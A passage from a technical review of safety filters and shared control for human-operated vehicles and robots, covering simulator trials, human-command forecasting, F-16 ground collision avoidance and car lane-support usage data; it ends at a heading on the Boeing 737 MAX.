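If people welcome an early correction when they aren't paying attention but find it a nuisance when they are, a filter could adjust its timing to their attention. Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, tried this with 21 people in a full-size aircraft cabin with a simulated view. The participants had to find and identify 15 or 20 ships, some of which could damage the aircraft if it came too close.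 They chose where to go on a map, and an autopilot flew the aircraft.

Each participant flew with three versions of the autopilot. The basic version would fly through the danger zones around hostile ships. The second had a barrier filter with a low, fixed decay rate, which let the aircraft use up only about a tenth of its safety margin per second. In the third, the permitted rate rose by up to a hundredfold while the participant looked at the main display, and fell again when they looked away. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the participant looked.

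| | No filter | Fixed barrier filter | Attention-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean mission time (s) | 229 | 367 | 241 |
| Damage to the aircraft | Frequent | Almost none | Almost none |
| Reported workload | Highest | Lowest | Intermediate |

The fixed filter made missions 60% longer because the aircraft slowed down and took detours well before it reached a danger zone. The attention-based filter was almost as safe and made missions only 5% longer, a difference that was not significant. But participants reported a higher workload with it than with the fixed filter.

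Both filters stay close to the planned flight and differ mainly in how early they act, so this trial compares early and late correction more cleanly than the racing trial. The later filter had a clear advantage in speed. It is less clear that attention contributed to this advantage, because Jimenez Cortes and colleagues did not test a filter that was always relaxed. If most participants looked at the display most of the time, such a filter might have done just as well without the eye tracker.

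The trial also measured how much the filter hindered the mission, not how much it intruded on a person, because the filter corrected an autopilot and nobody was holding the stick. People may tolerate a detour by an autopilot more easily than a tug on controls they are holding.

Neither filter was perfectly safe. Some participants picked a new destination when the aircraft was at the edge of a danger zone and flying at top speed, and the filter's calculation then had no solution. This familiar problem of acting too late to stop occurred even with the cautious fixed filter.

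Preferences may vary between obstacles as well as between people. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) describes a system that learns when and how strongly an operator wants it to act. The operator flies a drone with a hand-held stylus. A barrier filter calculates a safe input, but the drone still follows the operator's command. The stylus pushes back with a force proportional to the correction the filter would have made.

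After a flight, the operator watches a recording, feels the forces again, and makes them stronger or weaker at a few moments. The system then adjusts two numbers in its barrier condition to match these preferences. These numbers set how much weight the remaining distance and the speed of approach each receive.

In one recorded simulator session, learning a single pair of numbers for all obstacles reduced the mean squared difference between the actual and preferred forces by 19%. Learning separate pairs for two kinds of object reduced it by 23%. With a real drone, an operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third, and the system learned to provide these. Zhang and Tron did not compare the learned forces with standard ones in a trial with participants, but the demonstration suggests that a single decay rate may suit nobody, since even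 one operator wanted different timing and strength for different obstacles.

Some people may not want help at all. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to move three cubes into a basket with a robot arm in a cluttered virtual space. The arm had a barrier filter, a softer penalty for approaching obstacles, or no protection. The researchers tested each version with and without a second system that helped guide the hand towards the cubes, making six set-ups.

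When the participants ranked the six set-ups, one group preferred no help and the other preferred the barrier filter combined with guidance. An average rating would have hidden this split. The paper's summary reports greater perceived safety and trust with the filter, but the combined ratings did not differ significantly between any two set-ups, which is unsurprising with ten participants.

The soft penalty has some influence at any distance from an obstacle, while the barrier filter changes nothing until the arm approaches too quickly for the remaining margin. But only the barrier is a firm limit, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of acting earlier or later from the effect of using a soft or hard constraint.

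Most of these trials took place in simulators, but Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, tested a barrier filter in a real car on a closed track, at speeds of 6, 8 and 10 m/s. The driver tried to steer out of a lane that existed only in the car's computer, and could locate its edges only by noticing when the filter resisted. The car stayed in the lane, and its sideways acceleration remained below 2 m/s², about a fifth of gravity. The trial had one driver and did not compare the filter with any other. Vörös and colleagues did not study how much control the driver feels, which they leave to future work.

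### Which trials compare early with late correction

Only a few of these trials vary the timing of a correction, and they all vary something else too. None of the filters that people used was designed to minimise the total correction over the whole trajectory.

| Trial | Who was compared with whom | Bearing on early against late |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | 83 drivers in three groups: earlier filter, last-resort filter, no filter | Partial. The earlier filter also stays closer to the driver's input |
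| Jimenez Cortes and colleagues | 21 people, each with a fixed barrier filter, an attention-based one and none | Direct for mission time. No measure of felt control, and timing varies with attention |
| Petermeijer and colleagues | Drivers with continuous guidance and with guidance outside a tolerance band | Direct for forces that a driver can resist, but not for filters |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Drivers with takeover by button, automatic takeover and a shared wheel | Partial. Who begins the change of control also varies |
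| *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control* | Attentive and distracted drivers with adaptive guidance, fixed guidance and none | Slight. The strength of the guidance varies more than its timing |
| Guler and colleagues | 10 people, each with a barrier filter, a soft penalty and no protection, with and without guidance | Slight. Firmness varies along with timing |
| Chaubey and colleagues | 66 people, each with a late filter and with none | None, but it shows that people can feel in control with a late filter |
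| Broad and colleagues | 20 people, each with a predictive filter and with none | None |
| Zhang and Tron | Standard and learned forces on recorded data, and a drone demonstration | None, but one operator wanted different responses to different obstacles |
| Vörös and colleagues | One driver with a barrier filter | None |

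## Forecasting the person's commands, and how the filter changes them

A filter that minimises the summed correction needs the person's future commands, because every term after the first contains one. The person will give those commands after the filter has acted, in states that the filter helped to create. The filter therefore has to predict both what the person intends and how they will react to the correction.

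### Short and long horizons

The multi-step filter gets future commands by running an automatic controller in simulation, which is impossible with a person. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried substitutes that don't require access to the controller, such as fitting a linear rule to its behaviour near the current state, and these worked about as well as the simulation. A filter could fit such a rule to a person's recent commands, but the controllers they tested each had one fixed task, while a person can change their mind about where to go.

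The simplest forecast is that the person will keep giving the present command. For a driver coasting towards a wall, that means assuming they will never brake. How much harm this assumption does depends on the horizon. If the filter counts corrections over the next T seconds and requires only that the car can still stop afterwards, then at 20 m/s it will first brake 25 + 20T metres from the wall.

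With a horizon of one second, the filter starts at 45 metres, so it never disturbs a driver who brakes at 50 metres. But if the driver is asleep, the smallest sum of squares still possible from 45 metres is 79. With a horizon of three seconds, the filter starts at 85 metres, where the smallest possible sum is 42, but it also slows the driver who would have braked at 50 metres. The filter makes these needless corrections whenever the horizon exceeds 1.25 seconds.

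A better forecast would allow a longer horizon, but forecasts get worse further into the future. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) describes methods that predict one step at a time and build each prediction on the last. The uncertainty in these predictions grows substantially as the horizon lengthens.

### The "Less Is More" study

People have used one controller that minimises the summed correction, but it isn't a safety filter, because its task is to bring a machine to a target rather than keep it out of danger. *Human-in-the-Loop* (Chipalkatty and Egerstedt, 2010) describes an early version. Two people each pushed a simulated cart with a pendulum hanging from it, while the controller made the pendulums swing together and kept the carts a metre apart. The controller forecast each person's commands by extending their latest change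 in a straight line. One key press changed the force by 0.1 newtons, so after a single press the controller forecast a further change of 0.9 newtons by the end of its ten-step horizon.

The pendulums were swinging together within two seconds. But when the second person gave a command, the force on the first cart moved away from what the first person was asking for, which Chipalkatty and Egerstedt expected people to find disconcerting.

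They also described the trade-off in choosing a horizon. The machine must reach its target by the end of the horizon, so a short horizon forces large corrections. A long one spreads the corrections out, but the controller then relies on a forecast of distant commands. If that forecast is wrong, the corrections no longer reflect what the person wants.

In *Less Is More*, Chipalkatty, Droge and Egerstedt tested several forecasts with ten volunteers who had never driven a mobile robot. The volunteers used a gamepad to steer a small wheeled robot around a laboratory. They had to visit three goals in a set order and pass through an extra point on the way to the last one. The controller was given the locations of the three goals, but not their order or the extra point. It made sure that the robot reached one of the goals, and the person was responsible for following the order and passing through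 the extra point.

The volunteers used four versions in varying order, after up to three practice runs with each:

- manual control;
- a constant forecast, which assumes that the present command will continue, with a fixed horizon;
- a fitted forecast with a fixed horizon;
- a fitted forecast with an adaptive horizon.

The fitted forecast predicts each command as a weighted sum of earlier ones. The controller fits the weights to the person's recent commands, then feeds each prediction back in to get the next. To set the adaptive horizon, it runs this model backwards over the recent past and compares the result with what the person actually did. It shortens the horizon if the match is poor and lengthens it if the match is good.

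| | Constant forecast | Manual control | Fitted, fixed horizon | Fitted, adaptive horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to finish (s) | 46.5 | 60.8 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| Mean workload score | 30.7 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 53.6 |

The workload score comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about effort and frustration. All 40 runs succeeded. Every volunteer finished fastest with the constant forecast, which was significantly better than each of the other versions on both time and workload. Most volunteers also preferred and trusted this version. The adaptive horizon frustrated the most people, and nobody preferred manual control.

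Chipalkatty and colleagues blame a feedback loop in which the forecast changes how the robot moves, the person reacts to the movement, and the controller fits its next forecast to that reaction. They found that people's commands changed considerably when the horizon varied, so it was doubtful that a horizon based on past commands would be useful.

The controller's own formula suggests another explanation. The robot's position x changes by the input u at each step, and the gamepad command v is the change the person asks for. To reach a goal b in N steps with the smallest sum of squares, the controller spreads the shortfall evenly over the steps:

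u = v + (b − x − sum of the N forecast commands) / N.

With a constant forecast, the sum is Nv, so v cancels out and

u = (b − x) / N.

The robot heads straight for the goal at a speed that depends only on the horizon and its distance from the goal. The controller computes u for each of the three goals, and the person's gamepad command only determines which is applied, namely the u closest to that command. In effect, the volunteers were choosing a goal and letting the robot drive there, although they could presumably bend its path by switching between goals.

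With a fitted forecast, the formula becomes

u = (b − x) / N + (v − average forecast command).

If someone pushes the stick further and further, the model predicts that they will keep doing so. The average forecast then exceeds the present command, and the robot moves *less* in the direction of the push. A person would find this confusing and might push even harder, which would make the next forecast worse.

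The study is therefore good evidence that a forecast fitted to past commands can be worse than no help. It is weaker evidence that a constant forecast works well, because the best-performing controller hardly used the command it was forecasting. Chipalkatty and colleagues also tested the constant forecast only with a fixed horizon, and they measured time and workload, not the size of the corrections.

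### Forecasting part of the command, or the goal

*Safe and Effective Teleoperation for High Degree-of-Freedom Robots using MPC*, by Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, adapts their group's earlier multi-step filter for human operators. The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, has nine separate motions to control, which is too many for anyone to command comfortably at once. The operator commands a few, such as the movement of the base, and the controller works out the rest.

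At each step, the controller plans the next second of motion in ten steps. It minimises the sum of squared differences between the operator's forecast commands and the planned motion, but only for the motions the operator has chosen to command. As in the original filter, later steps can count for less. The design accepts any forecasting method, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that holding the command constant "worked well".

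In simulation, the controller succeeded in 97% of 100 tasks that involved reaching a target in open space. A program gave the commands, and a study with people is still to come. A rival controller that had learned by trial and error succeeded equally often, but the commands it produced were about nine times jerkier. The comparison doesn't show whether the forecast helped, because the two controllers also differed in other ways. The collision limits are soft, meaning that the controller may break them at a penalty, so it lacks the firm guarantee of the original filter.

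Following only part of the command also limits which changes count as corrections. If the operator drives the base, arm movements add nothing to the total, even when the operator doesn't want them. That seems reasonable for someone who is happy to leave the arm to the robot, but the total is too low for an operator who cares about both.

Other researchers forecast the person's goal instead of individual commands. This deals with one weakness of the constant forecast, which doesn't account for a person steering differently from different positions to reach the same object. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) uses where the operator is looking and which way the robot arm is moving to estimate the probability that the operator wants each of six objects in a box.

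Their controller then measures how uncertain the estimate is, as a number H from 0 (one object is certain) to 1 (all six are equally likely). It gives weight H to following the operator and 1 − H to moving towards the probable objects, so when all six are equally likely, it follows the operator's commands unchanged.

Twenty people used the arm to pick up objects in a set order. This controller cut the time per object by at least 61% and the operator's input by at least 60%, compared with two earlier controllers that based their help on distance. People also reported feeling in control. The drop in input doesn't show that the robot intruded less, because people also have less to do when the robot takes over most of the task.

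The uncertainty measure has a flaw that affects any filter built on it. When the controller is certain that the operator wants one of two objects but can't tell which, H is only 0.39. The controller then gives 61% of the weight to moving towards the objects, and because it minimises the average squared distance to them, it pulls the arm towards the midpoint between the two. New evidence may soon show which object the operator wants, but until then the controller overrides the operator without knowing the goal.

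Neither approach predicts how people respond to the robot. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) tries to predict this response with a series of model people. The first acts as though the robot weren't there. The method computes the robot's best response to that person, then a second person's best response to that robot, and so on. While running, the robot compares its actual movement with the movement each model person would have caused, giving more weight to recent evidence, and chooses its action using the average command it expects.

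In simulation, this gave the robot a lower total cost than assuming that the person fits the most likely model. The cost includes the task and both parties' effort, but not the corrections. The simulated people came from the same series of models, and the method cannot identify behaviour outside that series. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues warn that if the model misrepresents how someone reasons, help may come at the wrong time or be too strong.

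### Driving faster with support

Real people may respond in ways that no designer has modelled. According to *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026), an operator whose robot stalls in front of an obstacle may think the connection has dropped or the hardware has failed. They may then move the joystick abnormally, which raises the risk of a collision. A filter that forecast normal commands would therefore be wrong when a collision was more likely.

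Drivers also change their habits. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, asked 24 people to drive a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a winding lane only 2.2 metres wide, with cones on both sides. They told everyone to drive as they normally would while hitting as few cones as possible. Each person drove without help and with three kinds of guidance, all of which gently turned the steering wheel:

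- continuous guidance;
- continuous guidance that faded out between 125 and 130 km/h;
- guidance that began only when the car was heading for a position more than 0.2 metres from the centre of the lane, looking 0.7 seconds ahead.

The car had exactly 0.2 metres to spare on either side, so the third kind began when the car was about to leave the lane. It is the closest of the three to a filter that acts only at the boundary, although drivers could still overpower it.

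| | No guidance | Fades above 125 km/h | Only near the lane edge | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 106.4 | 108.3 | 113.3 |
| Time above 125 km/h (%) | 9.8 | 5.3 | 13.4 | 23.8 |
| Time outside the lane (%) | 7.2 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Workload score (%) | 47.8 | 33.3 | 42.2 | 32.8 |

People drove significantly faster with continuous guidance than without help. They still spent less than half as much time outside the lane, so the guidance made their steering more accurate. But driving faster leaves less time to react to anything else and makes a crash more damaging.

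Melman and colleagues conclude that guidance that acts only when the car nears the lane edge prevents the speeding. The evidence for this is mixed, because mean speed with that guidance was neither significantly higher than with no guidance nor significantly lower than with continuous guidance. The evidence is stronger for guidance that fades at high speed, since people drove significantly slower with it than with continuous guidance.

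Waiting to intervene also helped in an earlier trial at constant speed. Petermeijer and colleagues found that when continuous guidance failed just before a curve, drivers swerved dangerously from side to side. Guidance that acted only outside a tolerance band reduced this problem.

Extra speed reduces the advantage of early correction. If the driver in the wall example approaches 7 km/h faster, the last-resort filter's sum of squares rises 10%, from 160 to 176. The steady filter's sum rises 32%, from 40 to 53, because it grows with the cube of the speed. The steady filter's sum is still smaller, but a forecast based on how people drive without a filter would underestimate it.

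An early filter might encourage more speeding than a last-resort filter, because drivers would feel it act more often, and researchers have suggested that drivers adapt more to systems they notice. Melman and colleagues cite evidence that night-vision displays change driving more than electronic stability control, which drivers rarely notice. However, they also cite a 1996 finding by Sagberg and colleagues that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed other cars more closely. Drivers seldom feel anti-lock brakes working, so they may respond to what they know a system will do for them as much as to what they feel.

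### Learning with help

A person's skill also changes, which affects the chance that they will brake unaided. In the car example, that chance determined whether to correct early or late. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Racing Coach*, measured changes in skill among 48 people in a racing simulator. A computer controlled the speed, and the participants only steered. Everyone drove eight laps without help, then 25 training laps, then another eight without help.

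One group trained without assistance. A second trained with full assistance, in which a motor cancelled the driver's force on the wheel and the computer steered. For the third group, the assistance decreased during training at a rate that depended on the driver's scores.

| Mean score out of 100 | No assistance | Full assistance | Fading assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.5 | 39.2 | 49.6 |
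| After training | 68.0 | 63.4 | 86.8 |

The group with full assistance scored about 95 by the end of training, but this fell to 63 when the assistance stopped. These drivers had learned no more than people who practised alone. The group with fading assistance did significantly better than both. The final test came only ten minutes after training, so the trial doesn't show how long the skill lasts.

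Full assistance is far more intrusive than any safety filter, but the result shows how performance data can mislead a filter. A filter that estimated these drivers' skill from their training laps would have rated the second group highest, although that group was no better than the first. To forecast what someone will do unaided, a filter has to use the commands they give rather than how well the car performs.

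Even that may not be enough if people can't tell their own actions from the machine's. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proximal State Nudging* that a learner may credit their own bad input with a good result that the assistance produced. Small, early corrections seem more likely to cause this mistake than a sudden takeover, which is hard to miss, but no trial has compared the two.

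Their remedy is to steer learners towards situations where they have most to learn, and to help them less there. They identify these situations by comparing how well people do with and without help. If the results are about the same, the situation is either too easy or too hard. Sixty people tested the method in two simulated tasks, racing and parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with the method, ten alone, and ten with ordinary blended control, in which the computer's input made up 80% of the final command.

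In racing, practising with the new method improved people's unaided lap times about five times as much as practising with blended control. People using the new method also had about half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone, although those who practised alone improved their lap times the most. In parking, the clearest gains came when drivers started from an unfamiliar angle, where they improved more than seven times as much as with blended control. Practice lasted only two laps or four parking attempts, so these results concern the first stage of learning.

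### Does a filter limit the best possible performance?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not hold a learner back, at least when the learner is a controller that learns by trial and error. Engineers have long suspected that filters do. The theorem applies to a *perfect* filter, which replaces a command with a safe one only when the command would take the system out of the viability kernel.

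The controller receives a reward at each step and is trained to maximise the long-run total. It learns as usual, with the filter treated as part of its environment. If the learning method converges without a filter, it also converges with one, and the controller and filter together then perform as well as the best controller that never acts unsafely.

The main argument is that the filter doesn't lower the best performance a safe controller can achieve. Every input that passes the filter is safe, so no filtered controller can do better than the best safe one. The best safe controller gives only safe commands, which the filter leaves unchanged, so it performs just as well with the filter.

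Oh and colleagues trained a small robot car in simulation to reach a goal past pillars and, separately, to circle quickly inside a square wall. With a filter that simulated its backup manoeuvre before accepting a command, the car had no collisions during training. The final controllers performed as well as or better than those trained without a filter.

The theorem covers filters that act only at the boundary of the kernel. A barrier filter with a low decay rate changes some safe commands, so it may rule out the best performance. Suppose a driver wants to cover the 100 metres to the wall as quickly as possible without accelerating. The last-resort filter lets the driver coast for 75 metres and then brake fully, which takes 6.25 seconds. With the steady filter, the same journey takes 10 seconds, however skilled the driver is.

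A filter that minimises the summed correction needn't have this drawback, because the second step of the argument requires only that the filter leave the best safe driver alone. Whether it does so depends on its forecast. If it has learned to forecast a novice's commands, it may keep correcting a driver who has become an expert.

The theorem also assumes that the filter and the surroundings stay the same while the controller learns. A filter that updates its forecast of the person breaks this assumption, because the same command in the same state may later produce a different result. Volunteers in the "Less Is More" study faced a similar problem with the adaptive horizon, which they found the most frustrating version. A designer may have to choose between a forecast that adapts to the person and a filter that the person can learn to predict.

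The safety guarantee covers the controller and filter together. A controller can earn full reward while constantly issuing dangerous commands, because the filter makes them safe, but the controller may fail as soon as the filter is removed. People can develop the same dependence, as the drop from 95 to 63 in the racing simulator suggests. This matters less for someone who will always have the filter than for a driver who also uses cars without it.

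The reward depends on the input the filter applies, not the one the controller requested. The filter could therefore override the controller at every step without lowering the controller's score, as long as the task went no worse. This is a reasonable way to measure a machine's performance, but a person may mind the filter doing much of the driving even if their lap time stays the same.

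## Systems in service: aircraft and cars

Pilots and drivers can switch off many of the systems that correct them in everyday use. Their choices show whether people will put up with a correction for months or years, which a ten-minute simulator session can't show. The best records come from fighter aircraft for late, forceful correction and from lane support in cars for gentler correction.

### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

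In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity (9g). The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

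The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in late 2014. It repeats three steps throughout a flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now, by rolling to wings level and then pulling up at 5g.
2. It compares this path with a stored map of terrain heights, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path clears the buffer, the pilot's commands go through unchanged. If not, the system flies the recovery and hands back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

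Auto GCAS is therefore a last-resort filter, but it simulates a single manoeuvre instead of computing the value function V(x). As a result, it may act slightly sooner than necessary, for example when a turn would still have taken the aircraft clear of a hillside. But engineers can test a single manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots recognise it from their training. Experimental versions for less agile aircraft consider three or more manoeuvres.

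The engineers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, the second that it not impede the pilot, and the third that it avoid collisions. The system therefore stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and whenever a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

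Earlier systems had only warned the pilot. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identify excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of those systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Correcting too early can therefore make flying less safe if it leads pilots to turn the system off.

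### How engineers defined a nuisance

A recovery is a nuisance if it begins before an alert pilot would have acted. To measure this, engineers defined the *time available* as how much longer the system could wait before its recovery would just scrape the ground.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated their timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. The engineers concluded that a recovery was free of nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds available. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) call this interval the nuisance budget in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, and explain that earlier efforts had measured nuisance by height above the ground.

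The recovery also has to be forceful. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, explain that a pilot may regard a gentle recovery as unnecessary, because the pilot could have pulled up harder and later. They define a nuisance-free recovery by two conditions:

smallest clearance above the terrain = the chosen buffer

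at least one control at its permitted limit until the closest approach.

In the example of the car heading for a wall, the steady and tapering filters both break the second condition because neither applies the brakes fully.

The nuisance budget leaves little room for gentle correction. In a 5g pull-up from a 45-degree dive at 400 knots (206 m/s), an aircraft loses about 320 metres before it levels out. At 2g it loses about 1,260 metres, so the pull has to start 6.5 seconds earlier, more than four times the nuisance budget. These rough figures treat the pull-up as a circular arc in which gravity cancels 1g of the pull. If the pilot would otherwise have flown straight on, the sum of squared corrections for the 2g pull is only a quarter of that for the 5g pull. A filter that minimised this sum would therefore choose the kind of gentle recovery that pilots reject.

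Altunkaya and Özkol met their two conditions with a barrier filter. They varied its settings with the aircraft's pitch, bank and speed so that it would act late and hard. In simulation it kept an F-16 from hitting the ground in 849 of 850 dives, without nuisance activations.

### The record so far

Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. By 2019 the system had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft, and the count has since risen. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Neither count is dated, so the present total may be higher.

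These figures have no control group, but what would have happened without the system is often fairly clear. Altunkaya and Özkol cite research that puts total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds, and the student over Arizona lost more than half of the aircraft's altitude in ten seconds. The outcome is less clear for a pilot who was only distracted and might have looked up in time. Popular Science reports two cases in which unconscious pilots regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up and helped to complete it.

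The count measures safety but gives little information about intrusion. Assessing intrusion would require knowing how many needless recoveries pilots have experienced in service and how they would have responded to a system that acted earlier.

The evidence on acceptance is mostly qualitative. According to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees, pilots at first resisted the system because they didn't want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts. Many changed their minds after it saved its first pilot, weeks after installation. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Test pilots know the system unusually well, so they may trust it more than other pilots would. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will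 begin fitting the system to two types of its jets, which suggests that it considers the record good enough.

The test pilots also liked a cue on the display in front of them. Two arrows move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act, which warns the pilot early without making the system intervene sooner. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. This would be the same kind of adaptation as drivers speeding up with continuous steering guidance.

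### Why late correction suits this task

Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, and they nearly always pull out. In the car example, waiting gave the smaller expected sum of squares once the driver's chance of braking unaided exceeded about 0.91. A fighter pilot's chance of recovering from a dive unaided must be far higher. A filter that corrected every dive early would interfere with thousands of flights for each life it saved.

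When the system acts, the pilot is usually unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else, so a forceful correction takes little control away from them. Pilots are also used to a 5g pull, which would injure many car passengers. The system can wait to act because it can predict the aircraft's recovery accurately: the ground stays still, the aircraft carries a map of it, and engineers know how the aircraft responds to its controls. By contrast, a system in a car approaching another car has to allow for what the other driver might do.

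*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), which the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored, evaluated a NASA version of the same approach for small private aeroplanes. The system protected the aircraft in 98.45% of more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, close to the 98% that the Air Force Research Laboratory gives for Auto GCAS.

The team then replayed the recorded paths of more than 8,000 flights by Cessna 172s, which are four-seat aeroplanes, to see when the system would have taken over. In 34% of the flights, it would have taken over unnecessarily at least once, mostly near airports. Some of the pilots were practising emergency landings, and others were touching down and taking off again without stopping. The system had a feature to stop it taking over near runways, but it didn't always work.

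A landing and a crash both involve flying towards the ground, so a filter can't distinguish them using only a terrain map. Most activations in the simulations also came too early, leaving a comfortable gap between the aircraft and the terrain. The F-16 system's good reputation therefore depends on a rule to act late, on excluding situations in which the pilot means to approach the ground, and on years of tuning.

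### Lane support in cars

Lane support comes in three forms. *Lane departure warning* alerts a driver who crosses a lane marking without signalling. *Lane departure prevention* also steers slightly, or brakes the wheels on one side, when the car nears the marking. *Lane centring* steers continuously towards the middle of the lane.

Lane departure prevention acts near a boundary, but much more gently than Auto GCAS, because its task requires less force. Suppose a car is drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s. Stopping the drift over half a metre takes a sideways acceleration of 0.25 m/s². Stopping it over the last 10 centimetres takes 1.25 m/s², which is five times as much but only about an eighth of gravity. A lane support system can therefore wait until the car has almost reached the marking without having to jerk it.

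The best figures on use come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports the settings that observers found in 2,384 cars from six manufacturers, which owners had brought in for servicing near Washington, DC, in 2023. The observers recorded only systems that stay off once the driver has turned them off. The institute did a similar survey in 2016.

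| System | Switched on, 2016 | Switched on, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Front crash prevention (warning or automatic braking) | 93% | 96% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 51% | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | not surveyed | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | not surveyed | 14% |

In the 2023 survey, 76% of cars had lane departure prevention active and 11% had only the warning on, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024). So about one driver in eight had turned lane support off altogether. The share with it on ranged from 56% to 99% across manufacturers.

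Annoyance is a main reason drivers switch off warnings. Lane alerts go off far more often in ordinary driving than collision alerts, partly because many drivers change lanes without signalling and the car treats the change as a drift. The two manufacturers that still relied on visual and audible alerts had much lower rates of use than the four that made the seat or steering wheel vibrate, or let drivers choose the type of alert.

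Drivers may leave a system on even if they don't like it. They were more likely to leave lane support on if turning it off meant going through a settings menu instead of pressing a button. Just over half of the cars in 2023 had such a menu, compared with one model in the earlier survey, so some of the rise in use from 51% to 87% may reflect the effort of switching lane support off.

Some evidence suggests that drivers prefer earlier steering. Cox and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Reagan and colleagues compared lane departure prevention systems that drivers tended to leave on with systems they turned off more often. The more popular systems intervened significantly earlier and prevented more drifts out of the lane. This is the opposite of the lesson from fighter aircraft, but the car systems came from different manufacturers and may have differed in strength, alerts and controls as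 well as timing. Drivers may also have kept the more popular systems on because they worked better.

Evidence from speed warnings points the other way. Drivers who used the audible warning were more likely to set a higher warning speed than drivers who used only the visual one. They evidently found a more intrusive signal easier to accept if it came later. The comparison is suggestive at most, because only a small minority of drivers used the audible warning, and warnings do not correct what the driver does.

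### Steering towards the centre

The IIHS surveys didn't cover lane centring, so its rate of use can't be compared directly with the 87% for lane departure systems. The rates would also mean different things, because drivers typically turn on lane centring for a stretch of road, much like cruise control, and leaving it off on a short trip doesn't mean they reject it.

CollisionWeek's *IIHS Study Sees Lane-Centering Problems Limiting Drivers' Acceptance of Automated Systems* (2019) reports that drivers in an earlier IIHS study had confidence in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, but not in lane centring. This is weak evidence against continuous steering as such, because the drivers complained about how well the systems worked, and manufacturers have had years to improve their designs since then.

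The trade magazine Work Truck finds little evidence that continuous steering prevents more crashes in practice, though it argues that keeping the car from nearing the marking at all should do so. The clearest test is of the Nissan Rogue, which buyers could get with lane departure prevention alone or with ProPILOT Assist, a package that combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that Nissan Rogues with both ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention had 44% fewer lane departure crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. In the same analysis, lane departure prevention alone made no significant difference to these crashes. Early correction may not explain the difference, because the apparent benefit was no greater on fast roads, where drivers are most likely to use ProPILOT Assist. If its steering had prevented the crashes, the benefit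 should have been greatest there. People who pay for the package may instead drive more carefully or in safer places.

The records of cars and aircraft also can't show which timing is better. A lane system may act several times in one trip, on a driver who is awake and holding the wheel, while Auto GCAS may never act in a pilot's career. Drivers will tolerate a nudge that would annoy a fighter pilot in combat, but they wouldn't accept a 5g swerve at the edge of the lane.

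### The Boeing 737 MAX

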